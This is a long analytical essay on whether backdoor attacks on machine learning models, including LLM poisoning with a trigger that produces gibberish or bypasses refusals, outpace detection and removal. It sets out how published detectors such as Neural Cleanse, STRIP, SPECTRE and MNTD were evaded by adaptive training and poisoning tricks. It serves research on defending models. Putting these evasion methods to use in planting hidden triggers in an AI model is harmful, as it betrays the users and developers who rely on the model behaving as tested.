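# Does the Contest Between Backdoor Attacks and Defenses Favor Attackers?

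## What is a backdoor, and what would it mean for attackers to have the advantage?

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that someone plants in a machine learning model and that appears only when an input contains a secret signal, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the model works as its users expect. The term comes from computer security, where a backdoor is a secret way around a login. That kind of backdoor sits in code that a reviewer can read, but a backdoor in a model is stored in its weights, along with everything else the model has learned. The weights are the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model does well on a set of examples.

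The standard early example comes from Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*. To a set of 8,612 images of US traffic signs, they added copies in which a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note covered part of the sign. They relabeled the altered stop signs as speed-limit signs and trained a sign detector on the mixture. The detector then classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. They also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the detector labeled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. On ordinary images, the detector's average accuracy was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a detector trained without the altered images. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell more, from 88.3% to 82.9%, but a customer who had outsourced the training would have had no second detector to compare with.

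*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested a backdoor that makes a large language model (LLM) produce gibberish when its input contains a trigger. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens, the word fragments that LLMs process. The trigger was the word SUDO in angle brackets, according to Anthropic, an AI company that worked on the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250. The team chose gibberish, a modest goal, because it is easy to measure. In another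 experiment, they trained a model to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger followed them.

### Keeping score

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants, which was 90.3% for the yellow square. Clean accuracy is the model's performance on inputs without the trigger. An attacker needs both to be high, since a model that fails ordinary tests won't be deployed. Souly and colleagues also measure near-trigger accuracy, which is how often the model behaves normally on an input with a similar but wrong trigger. When it is high, the trigger is harder to find by trying inputs that get closer to it, because the model usually behaves normally on near misses.

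A detector's true positive rate is the share of backdoored cases it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean cases it flags. Most detectors produce a score, and the operator picks the threshold for an alarm. A lower threshold catches more backdoors but raises more false alarms. AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, summarizes a detector's performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored case scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the detector scores every backdoored case below every clean one.

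A detector with a high AUC can still be useless. Suppose one query in a million carries a trigger, and a detector catches every such query but wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. Its AUC is at least 0.99, but it raises about 10,000 false alarms for every triggered query it catches.

### How a backdoor gets into a model

Attackers have three main ways to plant a backdoor, which differ in how much of the process the attacker controls. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attackers by this kind of capability in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

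In data poisoning, the attacker adds or alters training examples, and an honest developer then trains the model on a corpus that includes them. The attacker controls nothing else, and so cannot choose the training settings or adjust the attack by watching the model learn. The gibberish experiment used this method, which suits an attacker who can post web pages but has no access to the developer. In what NIST calls a clean-label attack, the attacker has even less control because someone else labels the examples, and the attack typically needs more of them.

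The second route is through the training procedure. Gu and colleagues imagine a customer who sends a model design to an outside trainer, gets back finished weights, and accepts them if they score well enough on a private test set. Such a trainer can poison the data, but can also change the learning rate or the batch size until the model learns the backdoor. Someone other than the trainer could also tamper with the code. NIST includes third-party libraries and the random number generator among the things an attacker might modify. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so an attacker who secretly picks the random numbers can influence the final model even if the data and settings look clean.

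Finally, an attacker can edit the weights of a finished model. In a simple version, Gu and colleagues found the neurons that responded only to their trigger and multiplied the weights feeding into them by 20, so that the backdoor would survive when a customer retrained part of the US sign model to read Swedish signs. Without the edit, the retrained model scored 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on triggered ones; with it, the scores were 68.3% and 45.1%. For language models, *BackFlush* (2026) describes an attacker with full control of the weights, who trains a smaller backdoored model on modest hardware, transplants weights from some of its layers into a large model, and uploads the result to a public hosting site such as Hugging Face.

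However a backdoor is planted, someone must later present its trigger to the deployed model. NIST notes that, among the attacks on predictive models it surveys, only backdoor attacks require control of both the training data and the inputs at test time. Defenders can therefore also look for the attack in the inputs the model receives after deployment.

Defenders also differ in what they can see. A white-box defender has the weights and can watch the model's internal activity as it processes an input. A black-box defender can only send inputs and read outputs, like a customer of an online service. (NIST uses the same two terms for what the attacker knows about the system, which often causes confusion.) Neither term specifies whether the defender has the training data. A developer who suspects poisoning normally has the weights, the data and the code, while someone who downloads a model has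 only the weights. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for recovering triggers, assumes the defender has the weights but not the training data.

### Four tasks for a defender

"Defending against backdoors" can mean at least four jobs.

| Task | What the defender works from | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Static detection | The model, with no triggered input | A correct verdict on whether the model contains a backdoor |
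| Trigger recovery | The model, with no triggered input | The trigger itself, or a pattern that sets off the same behavior |
| Runtime detection | The model and one particular input | A correct verdict on whether this input is activating a backdoor |
| Mitigation without detection | The model, or only its answers | Output in which no backdoor works, whether or not one existed |

Earlier work had proved that, under cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient static test will find. Runtime detection may still be possible, so Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied it in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. At runtime the defender knows more because they have the suspicious input. If they can work out what an honest model would answer on that input, a mismatch reveals the backdoor. The attacker modifies the model once, and the defender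 can then respond to each input as it arrives.

Static detection can succeed even when trigger recovery fails. *ToxScreen* reports that some poisoned models drifted far from normal on tests of truthfulness, and that the models became broadly easier to jailbreak, meaning to talk out of their safety rules. A defender could notice either change without knowing the trigger. Recovery can also be partial. In *TROJANZOO*, a 2020 platform for comparing attacks and defenses on image classifiers, Pang, Zhang and colleagues found that inspection tools often recovered a trigger that only partly matched the attacker's. A partial match may be enough to reject the model but not enough to write a filter for incoming images. One recovery method can also succeed where another fails. In *ToxScreen*, simple look-ups of individual tokens found triggers that optimizing whole prompts had missed.

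A defender who recovers a trigger and confirms that it works has shown that the model has a backdoor, so a backdoor that truly defeats static detection also prevents defenders from recovering and confirming its trigger.

A backdoor can be mitigated without being detected. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes any unseen germs and does no harm if there are none. Their methods need only black-box access. They query the model on randomized variants of an input and combine the answers, so a backdoor aimed at one particular input rarely affects the result. The proofs cover only cases where the true answers follow a suitable pattern, such as lying close to a linear function. Other methods alter the model itself. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) also separates removal from detection and notes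 that removal methods can work without knowledge of the trigger, though how well they work varies with the model and the attack. Detecting a backdoor does not guarantee that it can be removed safely. When Pang and colleagues found a backdoor and trained the model to unlearn it, the unlearning sometimes introduced new weaknesses.

### Three meanings of "attackers are favored"

From the study of the 250 documents, Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow. Anthropic, presenting the same results, calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker must commit to the poisoned examples before the defender inspects the data and the model. These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, since the first is about how hard an attack is and the second is about who moves first. Goldwasser and colleagues, looking at the field as a whole, see a game of cat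 and mouse in which neither side has a clear upper hand. Saying that attackers have the advantage can mean three different things, and each needs its own evidence. For each one, it also matters whether the advantage is structural, meaning that it follows from the rules of the contest and would survive better tools and more effort by defenders.

The breakability claim is that an attacker who knows a published defense, which security researchers call an adaptive attacker, can always get around it. The evidence for this is successful attempts to break particular defenses, and it grows with the number and variety of defenses broken. Pang and colleagues found most of the defenses they tested ineffective against adaptive attacks, but they also found that combining complementary ones made the defense much more robust. A defense that survived years of competent, motivated attack would count against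 the claim, and so would a certified defense, which has a mathematical guarantee. NIST describes several certified defenses that split the training data into separate parts, train a model on each, and let the models vote, so that a few poisoned examples can corrupt only a few votes. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the defense, but only while the poison reaches few enough of the parts, and it doesn't cover an attacker who edits the weights.

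The impossibility claim is much stronger. It is that no efficient defense, including those not yet invented, works against the best attack. "Efficient" here means that the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. Breaking existing defenses can't establish this claim, because better defenses may exist. It takes a proof, and the known proofs rest on cryptographic assumptions that are widely believed but unproved. Refuting the claim requires an efficient defense that is proved to work for the same class of models and the same defensive task. In the runtime game that Christiano and colleagues define, an efficient defender can protect any class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples. Under cryptographic assumptions, however, no efficient defender can protect the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which covers roughly everything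 a computer can compute in reasonable time. Whether the claim is true therefore depends on which models it covers. It also matters whether a single attack defeats every defense or each defense has some attack that defeats it, since in the second case the attacker has to know the defense first.

The cost claim is about money and labor, and it could hold even if good defenses exist. The 250 documents come to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of what the 13-billion-weight model trained on. That model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, so the cost of screening the whole corpus grows while the attacker's cost stays the same. Souly and colleagues also cite an estimate that an attacker could tamper with up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would be about 0.27% of DOLMA, a public training corpus. That is over a thousand times the share that was enough in their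 experiment.

But the number of documents needed is only part of an attacker's difficulty. According to Anthropic, the main obstacle is getting material into the training corpus at all, and someone who can place one page can always make it longer. The backdoor must then survive further training. Souly and colleagues did not test whether theirs would survive realistic safety training, but further training on clean text gradually weakened a related backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German.

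Defenses can reduce a model's accuracy as well as use computing time. Pang and colleagues tested defenses on an image classifier that had no backdoor and was 95.4% accurate. Pruning rarely used neurons lowered its accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while passing each image through a second network to remove possible triggers lowered it by 11.2 points. Computing demands can also be large, and one detector that NIST describes needs thousands of specially trained models before it can judge a single suspect model. Testing the claim that defending takes more resources than attacking would require measuring, in the same units and as models grow, what an attacker spends on a backdoor that survives to deployment and what a defender spends to stop it. The claim would be supported if the gap widened with scale, and weakened if a low-effort precaution added more to the attacker's work than to the defender's.

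## Does the record of broken defenses show that attackers win?

The claim that defenses are breakable rests on a cycle that has repeated since 2018. Researchers notice that backdoored models share some statistical oddity, build a defense that looks for it, and report that it catches nearly everything. Someone then plants a backdoor without the oddity, and the defense misses it. The four cases below show what attackers had to change each time and what they gave up by changing it, though they don't reflect the current state of the art.

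### Four defenses and how they failed, 2018 to 2024

Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019, tries to reconstruct the trigger from a trained image classifier. For each class, it searches for the smallest patch that would make the model assign images from every other class to that one. In a clean model, no class should need a far smaller patch than the rest. A backdoor gives the model a shortcut into the attacker's chosen class, so the patch for that class is abnormally small. Each class's score is the distance between its patch size and the median size, divided by the typical distance. A score above 2 means that the class is an outlier with more than 95% probability.

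Pang and colleagues found an average score of 3.08 for models with a simple, fixed BadNets-style trigger. The score fell to 1.66, below the cutoff, when the attacker tuned the trigger and the weights together instead of fixing the trigger first. Because the trigger and weights then fit each other, the model needs less distortion to carry the backdoor, and the shortcut no longer stands out. The attacker must control training, so someone who can only slip examples into a dataset can't use this attack.

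STRIP, also from 2019, is a runtime detector that overlays an incoming image on several clean ones and checks whether the model's prediction changes. Predictions for an ordinary image vary because the overlays obscure it, while a triggered image keeps producing the attacker's class because the trigger dominates every mixture. At a fixed 5% false positive rate, STRIP detected 99% of the triggered inputs from the attack that had evaded Neural Cleanse. Pang and colleagues then adapted that attack to evade STRIP by adding training images that carried a faint copy of the trigger but kept their true labels. This taught the model to ignore a diluted trigger and respond only to a strong one. For a 6-by-6-pixel trigger, STRIP's true positive rate dropped by more than 85 percentage points.

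Another family of defenses tries to clean the training data. A model trained on poisoned data represents poisoned images differently from clean ones, because it recognizes clean images by their content and poisoned ones by the trigger. Among the images labeled with the attacker's chosen class, the activity just before the model's final layer therefore forms two clusters. The defender deletes the suspicious cluster and trains again. Spectral Signatures introduced the idea in 2018, and by 2021 a successor called SPECTRE had made it much more accurate. Against a blended trigger, a faint pattern spread over the whole image, Spectral Signatures found 53.8% of the poisoned images and SPECTRE found 96.4%. SPECTRE's cleaning reduced the attack success rate from 89.0% to 5.7%.

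Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, defeated this whole family of defenses by changing only the poisoned data. They gave half of the images with the trigger their correct labels, so the trigger alone no longer determined the answer. The model had to combine it with the image's content, which drew the two clusters together. They also weakened the trigger in the training images, using a random half of its 16 pieces at lower opacity, and used the full pattern only in the attack. SPECTRE then found 6.9% of the poisoned images, and the trigger still worked on the retrained model 69.0% of the time. In a version with small patches, SPECTRE found none of the poisoned images, and the success rate after retraining was 94.8%.

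Disguising the blended attack lowered its success rate from 89.0% to 76.5%, even with no defense in place. The disguise worked with 150 mislabeled images, but with 1,000 the attack became much easier to spot because the model learned a strong signal for the trigger anyway. When Qi and colleagues used their knowledge of which images were poisoned to draw the best line between poisoned and clean images, a smaller difference between them remained.

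Detectors for language models failed in a simpler way. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) tested three detectors from the two families that had done best in recent competitions. Two of them reconstruct triggers, much as Neural Cleanse does. The third is a meta classifier, trained on clean and backdoored models to tell them apart by statistics of their weights. All three had worked well on benchmark models backdoored with ordinary training settings, so Yan and colleagues changed the settings. Gentle training used a sixth of the usual poisoned data and half the learning rate, and stopped as soon as the backdoor worked. Aggressive training used five times the learning rate and 200 passes through the data.

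After gentle training, the model responds to the trigger only just strongly enough for the attack to work, so a search that finds the right trigger doesn't identify it as one. Aggressive training makes the model respond to the exact trigger and nothing near it, so close guesses can't guide the search. It also moves the weights far outside the range that the meta classifier was trained on. On a hate-speech dataset, the meta classifier's accuracy on backdoored models dropped from 100% to 0%. Each training style made backdoors harder to find in 12 of 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. The attacker didn't need to study any particular detector. However, the experiments covered only one language model from 2019 and two yes-or-no classification tasks. Yan and colleagues suggest an obvious fix, adding gently and aggressively trained models to the detector's training set, but they did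 not test it.

### How the field tests its defenses

Four cases are too few to show how typical they are. *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), by Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), covers 183 defenses. It includes all 181 backdoor defense papers from nine leading conferences, four in security and five in AI, between 2018 and 2025. It also includes STRIP and a 2018 pruning method because so many later papers use them for comparison. For each defense, it records what the defender could see and do, which attacks and datasets the designers used, and what they measured.

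Nearly 60% of the defenses work on a finished model, and 33% change how training runs. Very few screen the data before training. Many defenses assume resources that a real user may lack, such as the clean training data or a set of extra models for comparison. About 58% of the papers consider an adaptive attacker (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences). Over 73% of the defenses were tried on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs. Only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The two most common test attacks date from 2017, and none of the top five is newer than 2021. Most of these attacks use visible triggers and false labels. Nine of the 183 papers measured how stealthy the attack was, and about 5% reported how long the defense took to run.

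Abad and colleagues then reran 15 of the defenses against five published attacks, on four model architectures and three datasets, in more than 3,000 experiments that took 170 days of computing. Most defenses did well on handwritten digits and badly on harder images. On ImageNet-1K, the largest dataset, only Metasift worked, holding the attack success rate at or below 1% while the model kept 66% to 80% accuracy. The others left the backdoor working, ruined the model, or did not finish in time. But on CIFAR-100, a mid-sized dataset, Metasift stopped the hardest attack only by driving accuracy on clean images below 10%.

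These failures are weaker evidence of attackers' strength than they seem. The five attacks were off-the-shelf, so many of the defenses failed before anyone had tailored an attack to them. Some may also have failed because Abad and colleagues kept every defense at its default settings, which they acknowledge probably made several look worse than they are. The study does show that a high score in a defense paper is a poor guide for practitioners to how well the defense will work on a different model or dataset.

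### Results on models that the detectors had not seen

Competitions avoid some of these problems, because the organizers build the test models and keep the answers secret. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 contest in which entrants had to say which of 3,000 image classifiers contained a backdoor, also called a trojan. Half of them did. The organizers had trained the backdoored networks to resemble clean ones, which made the established detectors less accurate. Neural Cleanse, the best of the three baseline detectors, reached an AUC of 0.737 on the held-out networks, while the winning team reached 0.9998. The best team named the attacker's target class 98.6% of the time, against 55.7% for the best baseline. Entrants did worse at locating the trigger, where the winner's guess overlapped the true trigger area by 28.4%, against 6.6% for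 the best baseline.

In a separate track for attackers, each team built 200 backdoored digit classifiers with an attack success rate above 97%, and the organizers scored teams on how well their classifiers evaded three known detectors. The best detector reached an AUC of 0.941 on ordinary backdoors but only 0.493 on the winning team's. The scoring was flawed because it rewarded teams for pushing two of the detectors below 0.5, where a defender could do better than chance by reversing the ranking. But the third detector fell to chance, even though the organizers had trained it on the same networks it was tested on.

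The organizers then used one of the top three evasion methods to train 1,000 new networks and invited detection teams to try again. The baselines scored between 0.490 and 0.603, but two teams scored 1.00. One of them had trained a classifier on the networks' raw weights, which hardly anyone had expected to work because networks have so many weights.

So the same pattern runs in the other direction. Attackers beat every detector they could test against, and a new detector then beat their attack completely. This is limited evidence for defenders, because the networks were tiny, a classifier of that kind has to learn from labeled examples of backdoored models, and the attackers had no chance to respond to the new detector.

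IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started the largest program of this sort, TrojAI, in 2020. Teams submitted their detectors as software packages, NIST ran them on models the teams had never seen, and the scores went on a public leaderboard (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, *Trojan Detection Evaluation*, 2020). The rounds began with image classifiers in June 2020 and moved through text classification, object detection, game-playing agents and malware detection before reaching LLMs in April 2024. NIST warns that a leaderboard score measures a detector's performance on one dataset, not its general quality.

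Yan and colleagues ran their three detectors on 140 sentiment classifiers from TrojAI's January 2022 round. Trigger reconstruction caught 81% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 4% of the clean ones. The other two detectors each caught 69% of the backdoored models, and they wrongly flagged 17% and 0% of the clean ones. But trigger reconstruction was nearly useless on one of the datasets that Yan and colleagues built themselves, even with ordinary training settings.

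The program's final report, by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, sorts the successful detectors into two groups. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has reference models, but the anomalies become statistically insignificant in large models. Trigger reconstruction takes much more computing, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew. Neither method transferred easily between kinds of model, and teams had to do significant new work for each domain.

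They also found that models can develop "natural trojans" with no attacker involved, by learning a false shortcut such as associating cows with grass. A scanner may report such a shortcut and an attacker may exploit it, so the line between a flawed model and a sabotaged one is unclear. Reese and colleagues describe a security crisis for LLMs, because the number of possible inputs is so large and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation instead of a fixed string. They think this makes traditional detection methods obsolete. This argument supports attackers more strongly than any single broken defense does, because it concerns the size of the search and would hold even if attackers made no effort to hide.

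### From "all were broken" to "all will be"

We can infer future failures from past ones only if the past failures are a fair sample, and there are several reasons to doubt that they are.

Not all defenses have been broken. Most of the 183 defenses have probably never faced an attack built specifically for them, and of the 15 that Abad and colleagues tested, Metasift still worked on the hardest dataset. The defenses that were broken had often passed only weak tests. If designers test a defense only on fixed attacks from 2017, a later break reveals a gap in their testing more than a limit on what defenses can do. Even the 58% of papers that consider an adaptive attacker may not help much, because the person playing the attacker usually built the defense and hopes that it works. The strongest evidence that attackers win would be defenses that survived serious attempts by outsiders and were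 broken later, but the record has few clear examples.

Publishing incentives distort the record of both defenses and attacks. Abad and colleagues blame some of the poor testing of defenses on pressure to publish quickly, which adds defenses to the literature that were never likely to last. A failed attempt to break a well-known defense usually doesn't make a good paper, so published attempts probably succeed more often than attempts overall.

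Part of the inference survives these objections. In all four historical cases, the defense relied on a by-product of the way people usually plant backdoors, not on something a backdoor needs in order to work. A trigger doesn't have to be an unusually small patch, and poisoned examples don't have to form their own cluster. Attackers removed these by-products with modest sacrifices. Qi and colleagues' blended trigger lost 12.5 points of attack success, and Yan and colleagues changed their training settings. The next defense that depends on a single by-product will very likely fail in the same way once attackers have read about it.

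Pang and colleagues' finding that complementary defenses are stronger together has a simple explanation, which is that hiding from one detector can expose the attack to another. Their measurements on CIFAR-10 classifiers show this clearly:

| Attack | Neural Cleanse score (above 2 is suspicious) | Triggered inputs that STRIP caught | Points of attack success lost when the defender adds random noise to inputs |
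|---|---|---|---|
| Simple fixed trigger (BadNets) | 3.08 | 7% | 0.5 |
| Backdoor tuned to survive later retraining | 2.12 | 91% | 0.0 |
| Extra module that recognizes the trigger | 0.04 | 10% | 89.1 |
| Trigger and weights tuned together | 1.66 | 99% | 0.0 |

Each attack fails against at least one of the three defenses, and no defense stops all four. Pang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they adapted an attack to evade STRIP. Teaching the model to ignore faint triggers made the backdoor easier to detect with ABS, a tool that inspects a finished model for neurons that push its answers toward one class. ABS reported a backdoor in all ten classes.

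This evidence is encouraging for defenders but thin. The attacker in that experiment adapted only to STRIP and didn't try to fool both tools together. Abad and colleagues also mention an attack called Grond that is stealthy in its inputs, in the model's internal representations and in the weights, so hiding a backdoor in one place doesn't always expose it in another. Published work doesn't settle whether an attacker can evade five unrelated detectors with acceptable trade-offs.

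Cryptography escaped this kind of cycle. Analysts repeatedly broke FEAL, a cipher that appeared in Japan in 1987, and in the process refined two general techniques, differential and linear cryptanalysis, that became standard tests for new designs. Rijndael's designers built it to resist both, and NIST adopted it in 2001 as the Advanced Encryption Standard. Two decades of public scrutiny produced no practical attack on the full cipher, so it would have been wrong to conclude from FEAL that every cipher would be broken.

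Each cipher break taught designers about a whole class of attacks and gave them a way to measure resistance to it. Breaks have been less useful in this way in backdoor research. Abad and colleagues found no common set of tests or even of metrics, so a new defense can pass its own evaluation without facing the attacks that broke earlier ones. Backdoor attackers also have the advantage of holding the secret, which is the trigger, and the defender has to find it or work around it. With a cipher, the user holds a secret key that the attacker lacks. The success of ciphers therefore shows that a run of breaks can end, but not that this one will end in the defender's favor.

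Cryptographers assume that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues applied that standard to LLMs in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They broke 12 recent defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in text that a model reads). Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defenses, while the original papers had mostly reported rates near zero. Purpose-built attacks had broken backdoor defenses in much the same way.

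The comparison is imperfect because the two kinds of attacker act at different times. A jailbreak attacker writes the prompt after the defense is running and can try again whenever one fails. Nasr and colleagues exploited this with automated attacks that repeatedly proposed, scored and revised prompts, and with a contest in which more than 500 people did the same by hand. Anthropic calls poisoning somewhat defense-favored because a backdoor attacker must commit before the inspection. If the defense is already public, the attacker can rehearse against it in private, as Qi and colleagues did with SPECTRE, and is then in much the same position as a jailbreak attacker. If the defender builds the detector later or keeps it secret, the attacker has to guess what it will look for. In the 2022 contest, the evasive networks had beaten every detector available when their designers made them, but they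 could not change when new detectors arrived.

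## How much depends on who moves last?

Game theorists call a contest sequential when one player sees the other's choice before choosing, and simultaneous when neither does. The last round of the 2022 contest was sequential because the detection teams were responding to an evasion method that was already fixed. A small example shows how much the order of moves can matter.

### Two detectors and two backdoors

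Suppose a defender has two detectors but can run only one on each model. The attacker can plant one of two backdoors, each of which evades a different detector.

| | Defender runs detector 1 | Defender runs detector 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker plants backdoor A | Detector misses it | Detector catches it |
| Attacker plants backdoor B | Detector catches it | Detector misses it |

An attacker who learns which detector the defender will run can plant the backdoor it misses and always get through. If the defender picks the detector with a fair coin toss and hides the result, either backdoor gets through half the time. The attacker should also randomize evenly, because if they planted backdoor A 70% of the time, the defender would soon always run detector 2 and catch them 70% of the time.

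When both players choose 50/50, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither would gain by changing strategy alone. The equilibrium is mixed because the players randomize. The game has no equilibrium in pure strategies, where each player always makes the same choice, because whichever player was losing would want to switch. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) makes the same point about watching a computer network on a limited budget.

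A defender who can run both detectors always catches the attacker, unless there is a third backdoor that both detectors miss. In that case, it doesn't help to pick a detector by coin flip, keep the choice secret, or run both, and the order of moves no longer matters.

The general result is the min-max inequality. Let u(a, d) be the attacker's payoff from backdoor a against detector d, which here is 1 if the detector misses and 0 if it catches. Then

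$$\max_a \min_d u(a,d) \;\le\; \min_d \max_a u(a,d).$$

On the left side of the inequality, the attacker commits first and the defender picks the best reply. On the right, the order is reversed. In the example, the left side is 0 and the right side is 1. The inequality always holds because, for any backdoor a and detector d, the defender's best reply to a leaves the attacker with at most u(a, d), while the attacker's best reply to d gives them at least u(a, d). So in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, a player never does worse by moving second.

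Moving second may not help either. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two sides are equal if each player has finitely many options and can randomize, and the second mover knows the first mover's odds but not the actual draw. In the example, both sides then equal one half. The second mover's advantage therefore comes entirely from seeing the first mover's actual choice.

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) measured the value of this information in a related contest over adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model that has no backdoor. The attacker prepared the inputs on a stand-in model, either knowing or not knowing whether the target model had a defense. When the defender had to choose one option rather than randomize, seeing that choice never lowered the attacker's payoff. On CIFAR-10 it didn't raise the payoff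 either, because the game already had an equilibrium in which neither side randomized and both used a defended model.

### An attacker who trains against the detector

*Game of Trojans* (Sahabandu, Niu and colleagues, 2024) studied the contest with real networks. The main detector it tested was MNTD, which is static and needs only black-box access. To build MNTD, the defender trains many small clean and backdoored models, feeds them all random inputs, and trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart by their outputs. The attacker controls the training of the backdoored model and can build a private copy of the detector. The two sides then take turns, with the attacker adjusting the model to look clean and the detector retraining on the result.

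Sahabandu and colleagues write the whole contest as one formula:

$$\min_{\theta_T}\max_{\theta_D}\; \mathbb{E}[\log(1-h(z_T))]+\mathbb{E}[\log h(z_C)]+L_{\text{trigger}}+L_{\text{clean}}$$

Here θ_T is the backdoored model's weights and θ_D is the detector's. z_T and z_C are the outputs of the backdoored and clean models on random inputs, and h(z) is the detector's estimate of the probability that output z came from a clean model. The first two terms are large when the detector is right. The last two measure the backdoored model's errors on triggered and ordinary inputs. Because the maximum is on the inside, the detector is optimized against each model the attacker might choose, so the defender moves last.

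Their main proposition is that, at the solution, the outputs of backdoored and clean models follow identical distributions. The proof has the same form as the standard argument about generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce samples that another can't tell from real data. Call the two output distributions q_T and q_C. For any fixed backdoored model, the best possible detector is

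$$h^*(z)=\frac{q_C(z)}{q_T(z)+q_C(z)}.$$

Substituting that detector into the formula turns the first two terms, up to a constant, into a measure of how far q_T and q_C each lie from their average. This measure is zero when the distributions match and positive otherwise, so the attacker does best by making them match. The detector's estimate is then one half for every output, which is no better than guessing.

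The proposition implies that retraining the detector never helps, but only under strong conditions. The detector must be the best possible function of the outputs, and the attacker must find the exact optimum. The proof treats detection and accuracy as separate problems because the detection terms involve only random inputs and the accuracy terms only real data. In a real network the same weights determine both, so perfecting one may worsen the other. The result also covers only outputs on inputs drawn from one random distribution, not a defender who reads the weights, watches the model's internal activity or sends it realistic inputs.

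In an earlier paper with the same main title, Sahabandu, Rajabi and colleagues (2022) claimed that the attacker evades detection "with probability one". The 2024 measurements don't support a claim that strong. They cover MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SpeechCommand, a set of short recordings of spoken commands, with trigger patterns that either replaced part of the input or blended into it. After 20 rounds, Sahabandu and colleagues measured the AUC of the detector from the previous round, which the attacker had trained against, and of the detector after one more update.

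| Task and trigger | AUC on an ordinary backdoor | AUC when the attacker moves last | AUC when the detector moves last | Points of clean accuracy the attacker gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, replaced | 0.998 | 0.000 | 0.623 | 0.1 |
| MNIST, blended | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.831 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, replaced | 0.978 | 0.000 | 0.883 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10, blended | 0.966 | 0.000 | 0.878 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-100, replaced | 0.986 | 0.000 | 0.781 | 3.6 |
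| CIFAR-100, blended | 0.938 | 0.000 | 0.866 | 5.3 |
| SpeechCommand, replaced | 0.994 | 0.036 | 0.277 | 8.5 |
| SpeechCommand, blended | 0.999 | 0.000 | 0.753 | 9.0 |

The column of zeros is evidence against the proposition, even though the detector failed completely. If backdoored and clean models had identical outputs, any detector would score about 0.5, not 0. The attacker had pushed the backdoored models so far past the detector's boundary that they differed from clean models in the opposite direction, so reversing the ranking would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The attack left a detectable signal, but the detector had not been updated to use it.

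Retraining raised the AUC above 0.75 in six of the eight cases. The lowest score, 0.277, is worse than guessing, which suggests that the update hadn't fully adapted to the attack on that task. Sahabandu and colleagues say that their solution is a Nash equilibrium. At an equilibrium with identical outputs, the AUC would be about 0.5 whoever moved last. The two columns differ by 0.24 to 0.88, so the contest was still far from that point after 20 rounds.

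Retraining did not fully undo the attacker's gain. The detector had an AUC of at least 0.938 on ordinary backdoors, and no retrained detector got back to that level. An AUC near 0.8 may be useless to someone who screens thousands of models, nearly all of them clean. The retrained detectors also learned from backdoored models made with the attacker's own method. A real defender might not have such examples, and may then do worse even when moving last.

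The same study tested whether one attack could evade several detectors. With a different attack goal, in which a trigger shifts every class to the next, MNTD's AUC stayed at or below 0.063. Neural Cleanse, STRIP and a relative of Neural Cleanse called TABOR scored between 0.22 and 0.67. This is some evidence for the third backdoor that defeats both detectors. But the study did not adapt those three detectors to the attack, and Neural Cleanse had scored only 0.57 to 0.63 against ordinary backdoors on the two CIFAR tasks, so evading it there is weak evidence.

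### What hiding costs the attacker

On the harder tasks in *Game of Trojans*, making the backdoor stealthy lowered clean accuracy by up to 9 points. An attacker who poisons data has less control and faces a tighter constraint. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, argue that a poisoning attack must be both hard to detect and robust, meaning that it survives attempts to repair the model. Poisoning many examples makes the backdoor robust but easier to detect, while poisoning few makes it hard to detect but lets a routine repair remove it. The attacker needs both properties because an owner who detects even a robust backdoor can retrain or discard the model.

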